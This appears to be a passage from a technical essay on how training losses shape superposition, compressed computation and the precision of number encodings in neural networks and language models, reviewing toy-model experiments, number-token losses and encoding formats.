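Returning values unchanged is easier than computing something new from them, so researchers have also asked whether a network can compute more functions than it has neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Dan Braun and colleagues, seemed to provide an example. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 features, and it had to output each feature's value plus the ReLU of that value. Its squared error was lower than that of a "naive" network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50. They called this compressed computation but suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

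Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The original network gave each feature a fixed random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap by about 0.03, so the stream carried a slightly mixed copy of the inputs to the outputs, and the neurons had to correct for it. In effect, they were learning

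*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where *M* is now a matrix of small mixing weights. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network that had trained with the mixing returned to the naive loss as soon as they continued its training without it. The advantage also grew with the size of the mixing weights, up to about 0.03.

The rank argument explains why removing the mixing had this effect. Ignoring a feature that is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 adds 1/6 to the squared error, the average of the squared ReLU, so ignoring half the features gives an average error of 1/12, or 0.0833, per feature. If only one feature is active at a time and there are no biases, the outputs for positive inputs again form a matrix of rank at most 50, multiplied by the input's value. No choice of weights can then bring the error below 0.0833, so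 sharing neurons can at best equal the naive solution.

Mixing removes this limit, because the target is no longer the plain identity for positive inputs. Some combinations of features count for more in the target than others, and a network that fits the 50 strongest combinations leaves less than half of the total unexplained. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained weights lie mostly in the top 50 directions of the target, but they couldn't explain the whole solution. Weights they built by hand from *M* alone had a lower loss than the naive solution, but not lower than the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single training runs, without error bars.

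### Training on higher powers

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the loss instead. Their network takes 100 inputs, each zero 98 per cent of the time and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1, so two are active on average. It has 50 ReLU neurons without biases and a linear readout, and it must output the ReLU of every input. They trained it on L2 loss, the mean squared error, and on several losses that average a higher power of the error.

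The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the features' squared errors divided by their average, measures how unevenly a network learns the features. It is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. With L2 loss it was 0.999, because the network learned only half the features. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, so these networks learned all 100 features about equally well. The result hardly varied over ten random starts.

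The naive solution's L4 loss, the mean fourth power of the error, is about 28 times the trained network's. Adding a constant to the outputs of the ignored features to approximate their average only reduces this to 26 times. There is also some evidence from a network ten times the size, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, where L4 training gave a coefficient of 0.06, but the researchers didn't check whether it used the same mechanism.

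Borobia and colleagues found the same difference between L2 and L4 when they trained 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons. They compared each encoding's interference, under its best linear readout, with the lowest average possible for that number of features and neurons. In networks with twice as many features as neurons, interference was within 0.1 per cent of the minimum after L4 training but 19 to 32 times the minimum after L2 training, because L2 left some features with very short directions.

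However, random directions came within 2 per cent of the minimum without any training, so low interference isn't evidence that a network has learned a good arrangement. Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active before a linear yes-or-no readout must fail for some feature on some input. With 400 neurons, the limit was ten active features after L4 training, eight for random directions and one after L2 training. These limits are for the worst feature and the worst combination, and typical inputs are easier.

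### How the L4 network works

Each feature in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's L4 network has a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 on its codeword neurons and −0.02 on the others, so a positive input activates only the codeword neurons, while a negative input turns them off and activates the others very slightly. This is how the network approximates a ReLU for each feature.

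A swap test showed that the choice of neurons, rather than their exact activations, identifies the feature. The test placed the activations that one feature produces on the codeword neurons of another. It covered every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the strongest output was always the second feature's.

The readout's weights are nearly proportional to the encoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder. Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight on codeword neurons, the weight on other neurons and the overall scale of the readout. A network built from those numbers has 1.13 times the trained network's loss.

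The choice of codewords hardly matters either, as long as they overlap little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built networks from codewords they designed, with five neurons per feature. When they minimised the overlaps, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's if every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, and 1.36 times if the codewords were random. When they did not minimise the overlaps, the loss was 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's.

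The network's outputs are consistently too low. When a single feature is active with the value 1, its output is about 0.81. As in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, shrinking the active output reduces the errors that interference causes in inactive outputs. The linear calculation with equal overlaps gave 0.82 for the same numbers of features and neurons. The agreement may be partly luck, because the trained network has ReLU neurons and often has more than one active feature, but it supports the explanation that the undershoot is a response to interference.

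### Shared neurons or spare copies?

An encoding with five to seven neurons for each feature looks redundant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't report a test of deleting neurons, but we can roughly estimate the effect from their measurements.

Suppose one of a feature's five equally weighted codeword neurons fails. The feature's output falls by about a fifth, from 0.81 to 0.65. Two codewords share only about half a neuron on average, so another feature's output would usually be 0.16 or less, and the readout would still identify the right feature. With the original readout, the encoding is therefore redundant for identifying the feature but not for recovering its value. A new readout could correct the value by scaling up the remaining four neurons, but this would also scale up their interference.

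The failed neuron also belongs to about ten other codewords, so those features lose accuracy too. In the linear model with squared error, going from 50 neurons to 49 raises the total error from 50 to 51 whether or not the features share neurons, provided the readout is refitted. The naive network loses one feature entirely, while the shared network loses a little accuracy on each of about 11 features. Sharing limits the damage to any one feature but doesn't give the network spare capacity.

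The network uses several neurons per feature to reduce the largest errors. With one neuron per feature, two features would have to share each neuron completely, and the fourth-power error in the linear model would be 0.125 instead of 0.0056. Training doesn't reward protection against failure here either, so any redundancy in the codewords is a by-product of packing in more features.

### Four losses on the same small network

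Linda and Phil compared four losses on a linear network with two neurons. Each input had three, four or five features, only one of which was active, with the value 1. Squared error and L4 loss measure how far each output is from its target. Binary cross-entropy treats each output as a separate prediction of whether that feature is active. Ordinary cross-entropy penalises a low softmax probability for the active feature. They trained each combination of loss and number of features five times.

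| Loss | Three features | Four or five features |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | no consistent pattern, some directions almost identical | the same |
| L4 | directions spread out | directions spread out |
| Binary cross-entropy | directions spread out | two features roughly perpendicular, the rest dropped |
| Cross-entropy | directions spread out | directions spread out |

With squared error, the arrangement varied from run to run, which fits the exact tie. L4 loss penalises positive and negative interference equally, so networks trained with it avoided opposite directions as much as identical ones. When Linda and Phil made two of five features active at once, the arrangements were less regular for every loss they could use.

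Linda and Phil suggest that binary cross-entropy drops features because positive interference increases this loss especially sharply. A more specific reason is geometric. An output answers "yes" if its score is positive, and without a constant term, the directions that give a positive score all lie on one side of a line through the origin. Each feature therefore has to be alone on one side of a line through the origin.

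Three directions 120 degrees apart satisfy this condition, but four directions in a plane can't. A direction is alone only if the angle between its two neighbours, measured across it, is more than 180 degrees. With four directions, these angles cover the circle exactly twice and add up to 720 degrees, so they can't all be more than 180.

Either a constant added to each score or a third neuron would remove the obstacle. A line that doesn't have to pass through the origin can separate any one point on a circle from any number of others. So the networks probably dropped features because binary cross-entropy was tested in only two dimensions. The argument doesn't explain why they kept two features when three would fit.

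Ordinary cross-entropy sets an easier condition, because the active feature's score only has to be higher than the others. It doesn't have to be positive while the others are negative. Five directions arranged in a pentagon meet this condition in two dimensions. If the correct feature scores 10, its neighbours score 3.1 and the other two score −8.1, so softmax gives the correct one a probability of 99.8 per cent. Larger weights bring this as close to 100 per cent as we like. If the network instead drops a feature, all five scores are zero whenever that feature is active, and the loss on that input is ln 5, or 1.61.

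The pentagon is a poor encoding for a linear readout that has to return values, because much of each score is interference, but it is exact for a readout that only has to pick the highest score. Cross-entropy rewards giving the correct answer the highest score, so training can lower the loss almost to zero without removing the interference.

### Why squared error can still produce superposition

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues trains on squared error but still puts features in superposition, because it applies a ReLU to its outputs. Shi and colleagues work through the triangle. If one feature is active with the value 1 and the readout uses the same three directions, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which makes the result exact. The squared error is 0, compared with an average of 1/3 for dropping a feature, so the two options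 no longer tie.

This advantage depends on sparsity. If two features are active with the value 1, the network reconstructs each as 1/2 and the squared error is 0.5, lower than the average of 0.67 for a network that drops one of the three features. If all three are active, their directions cancel, the outputs are all zero and the error is 3, compared with 1 for the network that drops a feature. A linear readout gains nothing comparable from sparsity, because it produces interference even when only one feature is active.

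Without the ReLU, the toy model gave dimensions only to the most important features. This is consistent with an exact tie between sharing a dimension and dropping a feature, because the tie requires equally important features. In the earlier example of two features and one dimension, dropping a feature gave a loss of 1, and opposite directions of length 1 gave a loss of 2. If the network shortens both directions to 0.71, sharing also gives a loss of 1. When one feature is more important, dropping the other gives a lower loss than sharing.

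The compressed-computation network also contains ReLUs, but only in its 50 neurons and not on its outputs, so interference that reaches an output stays there. Elhage and colleagues trained another network, with a ReLU on its outputs, to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Under squared error, it learned to share neurons between features. Shi and colleagues describe one of its methods, in which a neuron shared by two features wrongly raises the output of the inactive one, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU removes the negative value. So a network doesn't need a higher power of the error to compute in superposition if its outputs can remove interference.

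### What carries over to language models

A language model trains on cross-entropy over the next token, so the tie under squared error doesn't apply to its last layer. As with the pentagon, that layer can give every token its own direction and still rank the correct token first, even with far fewer dimensions than tokens. Cross-entropy therefore gives a direct reason for the overlapping token directions that Liu and colleagues measured.

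Unlike a fourth power, cross-entropy grows only in proportion to the gap between the correct token's score and the highest score when that gap is large. When the scores are nearly right, small errors in them raise the expected loss by about half the errors' variance, with each token weighted by its probability. Cross-entropy therefore acts like a squared error for small mistakes, but one that weights tokens very unevenly. An error of 1 in a token's score adds about 0.12 to the expected loss if the token's true probability is one half, but less than 0.0001 if it is one in ten thousand.

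The features in the toy experiments all had the same frequency and importance, and the L4 networks learned them equally well. Features in text differ in both, so a language model may encode the frequent or important ones accurately and others coarsely or not at all.

A language model's loss also measures only the error in the predicted token, not the error in internal features such as the character count. How much an imprecise count raises the loss depends on what later layers do with it. The nonlinear neurons and attention softmax in those layers can suppress small amounts of interference, much as the output ReLU does in the toy model. This makes shared, approximate encodings plausible inside a language model. However, none of these studies tested the idea by training the same language model on different losses, and their networks have only one hidden layer.

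## How much exactness next-token prediction rewards

A more precise character count lowers a language model's loss only if it makes the next token easier to predict. The average gain per training token is the reduction in cross-entropy when the count matters, multiplied by the fraction of tokens where it matters. The extra precision is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds what the network would get by using the same neurons and dimensions for something else.

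Cross-entropy also measures how far a model can compress text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that arithmetic coding reaches the best possible lossless compression if it has the right probabilities. A token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions give a shorter file. The losses here are in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

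### What precision is worth at a line break

Suppose a model must decide whether the next word fits on the line. The slack is the number of characters that would remain after the word, so the word fits if the slack isn't negative. Assume, purely for illustration, that the model's estimate of the slack has a Gaussian error of typical size *s*, and that the true slack is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* characters centred on zero.

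If the estimate is *x*, the probability that the word fits is Φ(*x*/*s*), where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below the given value. The model can't do better than to predict that probability. Its expected loss is then the entropy

*h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), with *p* = Φ(*x*/*s*).

This is 0.69 nats when the estimate is zero and 0.11 when it is two typical errors away from zero. Averaging over the whole range gives

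expected loss ≈ 1.8*s*/*R*.

With *R* = 40, a typical error of 5 characters adds 0.23 nats to the loss per decision, and an error of 1 character adds 0.05. The extra precision lowers the loss by about 0.18 nats.

Most tokens don't involve such a decision. If 1 per cent of the training text has a fixed width, and one in ten of its tokens comes close enough to the margin, the saving applies to one token in a thousand. It then averages 0.00018 nats per training token, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the loss for a model whose total loss is 2 nats per token. Small gains like this can still be enough for a large model to learn a feature, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count shows.

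The model is usually also uncertain about the next word, which makes a precise count less valuable. Suppose its uncertainty about the word's length is also roughly Gaussian, with a typical size of 2.5 characters. The two errors combine to √(*s*² + 2.5²), so reducing *s* from 5 to 1 now lowers the loss by 0.13 nats instead of 0.18. Going from 1 to a perfect count lowers it by less than 0.01 nats, about a fifth of the reduction if the word were certain. Training therefore gives little reward for making one value much more precise than the others that go into the same decision.

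### What precision is worth in an exact answer

The calculation is different if the next token is the number, as when the model completes a sum. Suppose the model has an estimate with Gaussian error *s* and must give a probability to every whole number. The table compares the expected losses and also shows the chance that rounding the estimate produces the right answer. The losses assume that the model gives the best probabilities its estimate allows.

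| Typical error *s* | Loss at a line break, *R* = 40 | Loss on an exact answer | Rounded answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 nats | 3.03 nats | 8% |
| 1 | 0.045 nats | 1.42 nats | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.009 nats | 0.03 nats | 99% |

Reducing the error from 1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by about 1.4 nats on an exact answer, where any error affects the prediction. That is nearly forty times the gain at a line break, where an error in the count matters only near the margin.

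Exact answers are rare, though. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, report that number tokens made up 1.5 per cent of the answer tokens in a reading-comprehension dataset, which they believe is roughly typical of real text. Many numbers in text are prices, dates or page numbers that no calculation could predict. If a model could calculate one number token in a hundred, exact answers would make up 1.5 of every 10,000 tokens. Reducing the error from 1 to 0.2 would then save an average of 0.0002 nats per token, about the same as the earlier saving at line breaks, although line-break decisions are nearly seven times as common.

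### When another bit of precision stops paying

Rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits that a given level of exactness requires. As *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains, Shannon defined the rate-distortion function as the lowest rate, in bits, needed to describe a source so that it can be reconstructed within a permitted average error. For a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ and a permitted root-mean-square error of *s*, the minimum is log₂(σ/*s*) bits, so halving the permitted error requires one more bit.

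The formula is still a fair guide for a character count spread evenly from 1 to 150, even though such a count isn't normally distributed. Its standard deviation is 43 characters, so limiting the error to 5 characters takes about 3 bits, limiting it to 1 takes 5.4 bits, and limiting it to 0.2 takes 7.7 bits, close to the eight bits of an exact register.

When a model predicts a line break, each further bit of precision halves the error but reduces the loss by only half as much as the bit before. Reducing the error from 5 to 2.5 lowers the loss by 0.11 nats per decision, reducing it to 1.25 lowers the loss by another 0.06, and the next halving lowers it by 0.03. When the answer must be exact, each halving lowers the loss by 0.69 nats (one bit) until the answer is nearly certain.

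Suppose that one bit of capacity used elsewhere would save 0.00005 nats per training token. With the frequencies assumed above, the first two halvings of the error at line breaks save 0.00011 and 0.00006 nats per token, so both are worthwhile. The third saves only 0.00003, so the count should stay approximate, with an error of about 1.25 characters. For exact answers, each halving saves 0.0001, so the model should continue until the answer is nearly exact. If a bit saved three times as much elsewhere, neither the count nor the answer would be worth refining below an error of 5.

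So the same objective can favour an approximate count and an exact answer in the same network. It may also favour not doing a calculation at all, because each additional bit of precision in an exact answer reduces the loss by nearly the same amount. If the first bit doesn't reduce the loss enough to justify computing it, the next few won't either.

In real networks, the capacity needed per bit varies. Neurons and attention heads must compute a value before the network can store it, and computing it can take far more capacity than storing it. Gradient descent may also fail to find the best allocation. Even so, the calculation gives a reason to expect a mixture of exact and approximate encodings, which researchers have found for numbers inside language models.

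*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applied the compression view to whole models, measuring how much information their representations carry about inputs and outputs during training. A 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about the outputs, then lost information about the inputs, moving towards the theoretical limit on compression. A smaller model completed the first phase but didn't approach the limit. Most of the information in a model concerned local context, from the current token alone to a sequence of four tokens.

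This fits the idea that training discards whatever doesn't help prediction. But it is evidence about a model's total information, so we can't infer from it how precisely the model encodes any particular feature. A model could approach the limit while encoding one number exactly and another very roughly.

### Credit for near misses

If the correct digit is 9, cross-entropy treats 8 and 1 as equally wrong. A model that gives 9 a probability of 60 per cent has a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, whether it puts the other 40 per cent on 8 or on 1.

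Zausinger and colleagues' number token loss adds a penalty for distance. Its better version sums the probability of each number token multiplied by that token's distance from the correct value:

number token loss = Σ *p*ⱼ |*y* − *v*ⱼ|,

where *y* is the correct value and *p*ⱼ is the probability of the token with value *v*ⱼ. In the example, the penalty is 0.4 if the wrong digit is 8 and 3.2 if it is 1. With the default weight of 0.3, the total loss is 0.63 or 1.47. Another version squares the difference between the correct value and the average prediction, which can go badly wrong. If the correct digit is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the average is right and the penalty is zero.

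Ordinary cross-entropy still gives a model some incentive to learn which numbers are close together, because a model that often errs by a few units can lower its average loss by putting more probability on nearby numbers. In the illustration, an error of 5 gives a loss of 3.0 nats, whereas guessing evenly among a thousand numbers gives 6.9. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) states that cross-entropy gives a model no incentive to express how close values are, which is true of a single example but not of the average over many. Experiments also show that cross-entropy is good enough for many numerical tasks. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) found that networks trained with it to write numbers digit by digit did as well as standard ones that output a single value.

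Adding a distance penalty can still help. With the number token loss, Zausinger and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 220-million-parameter version of T5, an older language model, from 64 to 75 per cent on mathematics questions like those in its training data, and from 37 to 43 per cent on harder questions. A 3-billion-parameter T5 improved from 13.5 to 17.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Performance on the reading-comprehension task didn't change.

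Zuo and colleagues compared several losses on newer models. Their own loss, SMMD, penalises misplaced probability less when it is on a number near the correct answer. When the answer is 9, its main term penalises probability placed on 1 about eight times as heavily as the same probability placed on 8. A second term encourages errors to vary smoothly between neighbouring numbers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

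| Model | Number tokens | Cross-entropy alone | With number token loss | With SMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | single digits | 29.3% | 30.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | single digits | 55.0% | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0 to 999 | 67.8% | 64.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 0 to 999 | 55.7% | 48.1% | 57.7% |

The number token loss helped the two models that split numbers into single digits and harmed the two that have a token for every number up to 999. The same pattern appeared on arithmetic problems. Zausinger and colleagues had warned that tokens with large values can dominate their loss and make training unstable. With single digits, the loss penalizes the farthest wrong answer at most nine times as much as the nearest, but a token for 1,001 can raise that ratio to a thousand. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because the number token loss also harmed Qwen2.5-1.5B, which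 uses single digits, on another set of word problems.

### How much of the gain comes from distance

To test whether distance matters, Zuo and colleagues shuffled the values assigned to the number tokens. The loss kept its mathematical form but treated the wrong numbers as neighbours. They used only the main term of their loss in this comparison.

| Task | Cross-entropy alone | Shuffled values | True values |
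|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.0% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
| Arithmetic | 51.8% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| Reading a clock | 46.4% | 68.0% | 68.6% |

More than half of the gain on GSM8K, and nearly all of the much larger gain on clocks, remained after the shuffling. The true distances still did best on every task, but only by about a percentage point or less. Much of the benefit may come simply from putting extra weight on number tokens, which has the same effect as making them more common in the training data.

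*DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops the distance term. Its loss multiplies each digit's probability by a separate penalty for classifying that digit wrongly, so the pressure on a wrong digit weakens as that digit becomes less likely. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 52.9 to 55.1 per cent. Restoring the distances lowered it to 54.3. The full method, which also weights digits by their place in the number, improved five models by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

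The answers were also closer to the correct values without the distance term. On a logarithmic measure of error in GSM8K answers, where lower is better, cross-entropy alone scored 0.72, the number token loss 0.78 and the full version of DEL 0.63. So penalising the distance between digits doesn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to the correct values.

One reason is that measuring distance digit by digit can be misleading. By that measure, 199 is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 steps from 200, while 700 is only 5 steps from 200. Zheng and colleagues weight earlier digits more heavily to reflect place value, but still score each digit separately. They also point out that digits often serve as labels, as in addresses and serial numbers, where 8 is no better than 1 as a substitute for 9.

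A loss can reward an imprecise answer even when the model could give the exact one. Gaussian cross-entropy replaces the correct answer with a small bell curve around it. With the usual width of 0.5 and a correct digit of 5, the target probabilities are 79 per cent for 5 and about 11 per cent each for 4 and 6. Even a perfect model would have to give 5 a probability of only 79 per cent to reach the lowest loss. The number token loss avoids this problem because its penalty is zero only when all the probability is on the correct number.

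Gaussian cross-entropy had mixed results when Zuo and colleagues trained vision-language models to read clocks. It reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average error from 87 to 55 minutes, but the share of clocks it read exactly right fell from 46 to 38 per cent. Both measures improved for three other models.

These scores are computed from the models' outputs. A new loss could improve the scores by changing only how the last layer turns an encoding into probabilities, so a better score doesn't prove that the encoding has become more exact.

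### How the training text and tokeniser shape number encodings

Changing the training text can affect the encoding even if the loss stays the same. Fu and colleagues altered the 10 billion tokens they trained their transformer on, then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the probe from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
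|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random | about 0 |

The random replacements occurred as often as the original numbers but were unrelated to the surrounding words. The embeddings still contained waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, but the probe couldn't use them to find the last digit. The transformer therefore learned a usable encoding only when the number helped it predict the text, or the text helped it predict the number.

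The probes recovered a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 much better than after division by 3, 7 or 9, where accuracy stayed near chance. This makes sense if ordinary text rarely rewards knowing whether a number is divisible by 7. The result also fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that the base in which people write numbers determines the periods.

Fu and colleagues tested that explanation by training models only on addition. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. Each output token is the sum of two input tokens and any carry, modulo 1,000. For example, if the lowest groups are 600 and 700, the output is 300 and a 1 carries into the next group. Numbers that wrap around like this fit naturally on a circle. They tried two optimisers, which are rules for adjusting the weights. Both led to strong waves, and probes could recover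 remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

In the other task, each number and answer was a single token. No answer exceeded 999, so the training examples didn't favour arithmetic modulo 1,000 over ordinary addition. The encodings varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and the accuracy of probes for remainders stayed near chance. With one of the optimisers, the model eventually solved new sums from one set of starting weights but never did from another.

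How the tokeniser splits the numbers therefore affects whether models trained on addition develop a usable Fourier encoding. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the single-token task had only about 500,000 different sums, each repeated roughly a thousand times, while the longer task had far more variety and was much harder to memorise.

Changing the base provides stronger evidence for the link with arithmetic. In models that added six-digit numbers in base 10, probes perfectly recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues explain that a model can split addition modulo 10 into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5. It can't split addition modulo 16 this way, because 16 is not the product of two smaller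 numbers with no common factor greater than 1.

The optimiser also made a difference on ordinary text. With the same architecture and data, the score for the last digit was 85 with Muon and 72 with AdamW, a more established optimiser. Next-token prediction rewards correct predictions, which several encodings can produce, so the objective alone doesn't determine how exact an encoding is.

### Number formats designed by hand

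Engineers can build an exact encoding into a model instead of relying on training to produce one. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compares three formats that represent a number of any length as one token.

The simplest of these encodings, xVal, multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. Because transformers rescale their vectors, xVal must scale all its inputs to between −5 and 5, which makes nearby numbers hard to distinguish. In Kreitner and colleagues' experiments, xVal performed poorly on every task.

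FoNE, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, represents a number with sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. This makes addition easy because each number has an angle on each wave, and adding two numbers' angles gives the angle for their sum without a separate carry.

Multiplication has no such shortcut. A network needs information from many waves of both inputs to find even one wave of the product. Kreitner and colleagues show that the network must in effect recover the digits, multiply and carry as in long multiplication, then turn the result back into waves. As expected, small models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. An encoding can therefore be exact and still be inconvenient for the next calculation.

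Their own format, BitTokens, uses the same 64 bits that computers normally use to store a decimal number: one for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. It adds a second set of bits for the number's reciprocal, which makes division easier. To produce a number, the model predicts each bit separately, and a threshold turns each prediction into 0 or 1.

The training loss for BitTokens also ignores how close an answer is. If the correct answer is 7 (0111 in binary), an answer of 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while an answer of 3 (0011) gets only one wrong and has a lower loss, although it is farther from 7. Yet small models using this format became nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing numbers, so exact calculation evidently doesn't require a loss that is lower for closer answers. Giving all the bits equal weight worked better than weighting them unequally,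 because the last bits then had enough influence on training.

Models using BitTokens had trouble with powers and standard deviations, which need several operations in sequence. They were also worse at calculating averages than models that write numbers digit by digit. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model that spreads a number over several tokens can do part of the calculation at each one, whereas a model that writes it as a single token has to finish in one step. They haven't tested BitTokens in large models.

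Training, as well as the format, contributed to the high accuracy. Kreitner and colleagues generated 30 million examples of each task, started with easier ones and trained the model more on tasks it was doing badly on. In terms of the earlier calculation, they greatly increased how often exact numbers mattered. Presenting examples in order of difficulty substantially improved accuracy with every format they tried.

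### Exactness beyond the training examples

Training rewards exact calculation only on the inputs it includes. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, report that models trained on addition were almost always right on numbers no longer than the longest in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but none removed the sudden drop.

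Barman and colleagues conclude that the models learned patterns tied to the training range rather than the general rule. They compare this with the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about an operation called "quus". Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who had only worked with numbers below 57 couldn't tell from those examples whether they had been using addition or quus.

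But the collapse isn't good evidence that the models encode digits inexactly. A model might encode every digit exactly but be unable to line up the columns of a number longer than any it has seen. Some of the mistakes larger models make in long addition are of this kind.

### Rewards for correct answers

Modern language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program accepts only the exact answer, an almost correct one gets no reward.

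This changes the value of each improvement in precision. In the earlier rounding model, halving the error from 5 to 2.5 raises the chance of a correct answer by 8 percentage points, from 8 to 16 per cent. Halving it from 1.25 to 0.63 adds 27 points, and the next halving adds 31, whereas at a line break each halving was worth less than the one before. Exact answers are also far more common in mathematical training problems than in ordinary text, so precision both gains more per answer and matters more often.

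The reward depends on the final answer, not on where the model calculates it, so a model can learn to write out the steps or call a calculator instead of encoding the result more precisely. Once the model writes a digit, later steps use that token instead of the uncertain estimate behind it. A long multiplication then needs only a series of small calculations, each of which the model may already do well.

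Kreitner and colleagues' tests of eight leading models from 2025 suggest that much of the models' accuracy in arithmetic comes from written steps. Almost all the models were good at addition whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. But on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, the models that used little or no written reasoning scored below 60 per cent on a measure of how many leading digits were right. For numbers with 15 significant digits, that means fewer than nine correct digits before the first mistake. Models that did much better used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on one hard calculation.

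The comparison shows that a model's final answers can be much more exact than the calculations it can do without writing anything down. It doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways. Some of the systems could also have used hidden tools despite instructions not to, and companies have since released newer models.

Written steps could still favour more exact encodings. If a solution takes 100 steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the whole solution is right only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is right 90 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning might therefore make the encoding of a single digit or carry more reliable, while doing little to encourage internal calculation of the whole product. This incentive is weaker if the model checks its work and corrects its mistakes.

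Researchers have started to apply such rewards to numerical prediction. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to predict numbers digit by digit and compares it with the number token loss, among other methods. A reward can depend on the finished number, which avoids scoring 199 and 200 as if they were far apart. *Decoding-based Regression* listed the effect of reward-based training on numerical prediction as an open question.

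A model may answer better after reinforcement learning because its encodings are more exact or because it uses written steps better. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could fit the same probes to one model before and after this training, on problems it must answer immediately. More exact encodings would reduce the probes' error, whereas better use of written steps would improve the answers only when the model could write before answering.

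## When weight penalties, dropout and noise reward spreading a value

Limited width leaves a language model little room for spare copies of a value, so if it keeps any, something else in training must favour them. Weight penalties, dropout and noise could all do so, but only under certain conditions, which we can work out exactly for a single value.

Suppose one layer writes a value *x* to *n* neurons and the next layer reads it back. A neuron with writing weight *u* and reading weight *v* has activation *ux* and contributes *uvx* to the result. The result is correct when the products *uv* add up to 1. One neuron can achieve this with both weights at 1, and ten identical neurons can achieve it if each contributes 0.1*x*. The table compares the two, using the weights that minimise each quantity. The first four quantities are penalties, and the other four are variances of the error in the recovered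 value, scaled so that the single neuron's variance is 1.

| Pressure | One neuron | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty on reading weights only | 1 | 0.1 |
| L1 penalty on reading weights only | 1 | 1 |
| L2 penalty on writing and reading weights | 2 | 2 |
| L1 penalty on writing and reading weights | 2 | 6.3 |
| Dropout of half the neurons | 1 | 0.1 |
| Separate noise in each neuron, with each neuron's size capped | 1 | 0.1 |
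| Separate noise in each neuron, with total energy fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Noise already in the input | 1 | 1 |

### Why ordinary weight decay doesn't pay for copies

An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Suppose that only the reading weights are penalised and that every neuron already holds *x*. Ten reading weights of 0.1 have an L2 penalty of 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, whereas a single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. With *n* equal weights that sum to 1, the L2 penalty is 1/*n*. The L1 penalty is 1 for any set of positive weights with that sum.

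Weight decay, the usual L2 penalty, normally applies to the writing weights too, which removes the advantage of spreading a value. For each neuron, *u*² + *v*² is at least 2*uv*, because the difference is (*u* − *v*)². The products *uv* add up to 1, so the total penalty is at least 2. One neuron reaches that minimum with two weights of 1, and ten copies reach it with twenty weights of about 0.32. An uneven split can reach it too. Since the penalty is the same either way, copies aren't worthwhile if the network could use the neurons for other features.

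An L1 penalty on both layers favours a single neuron, because the twenty weights of 0.32 add up to 6.3.

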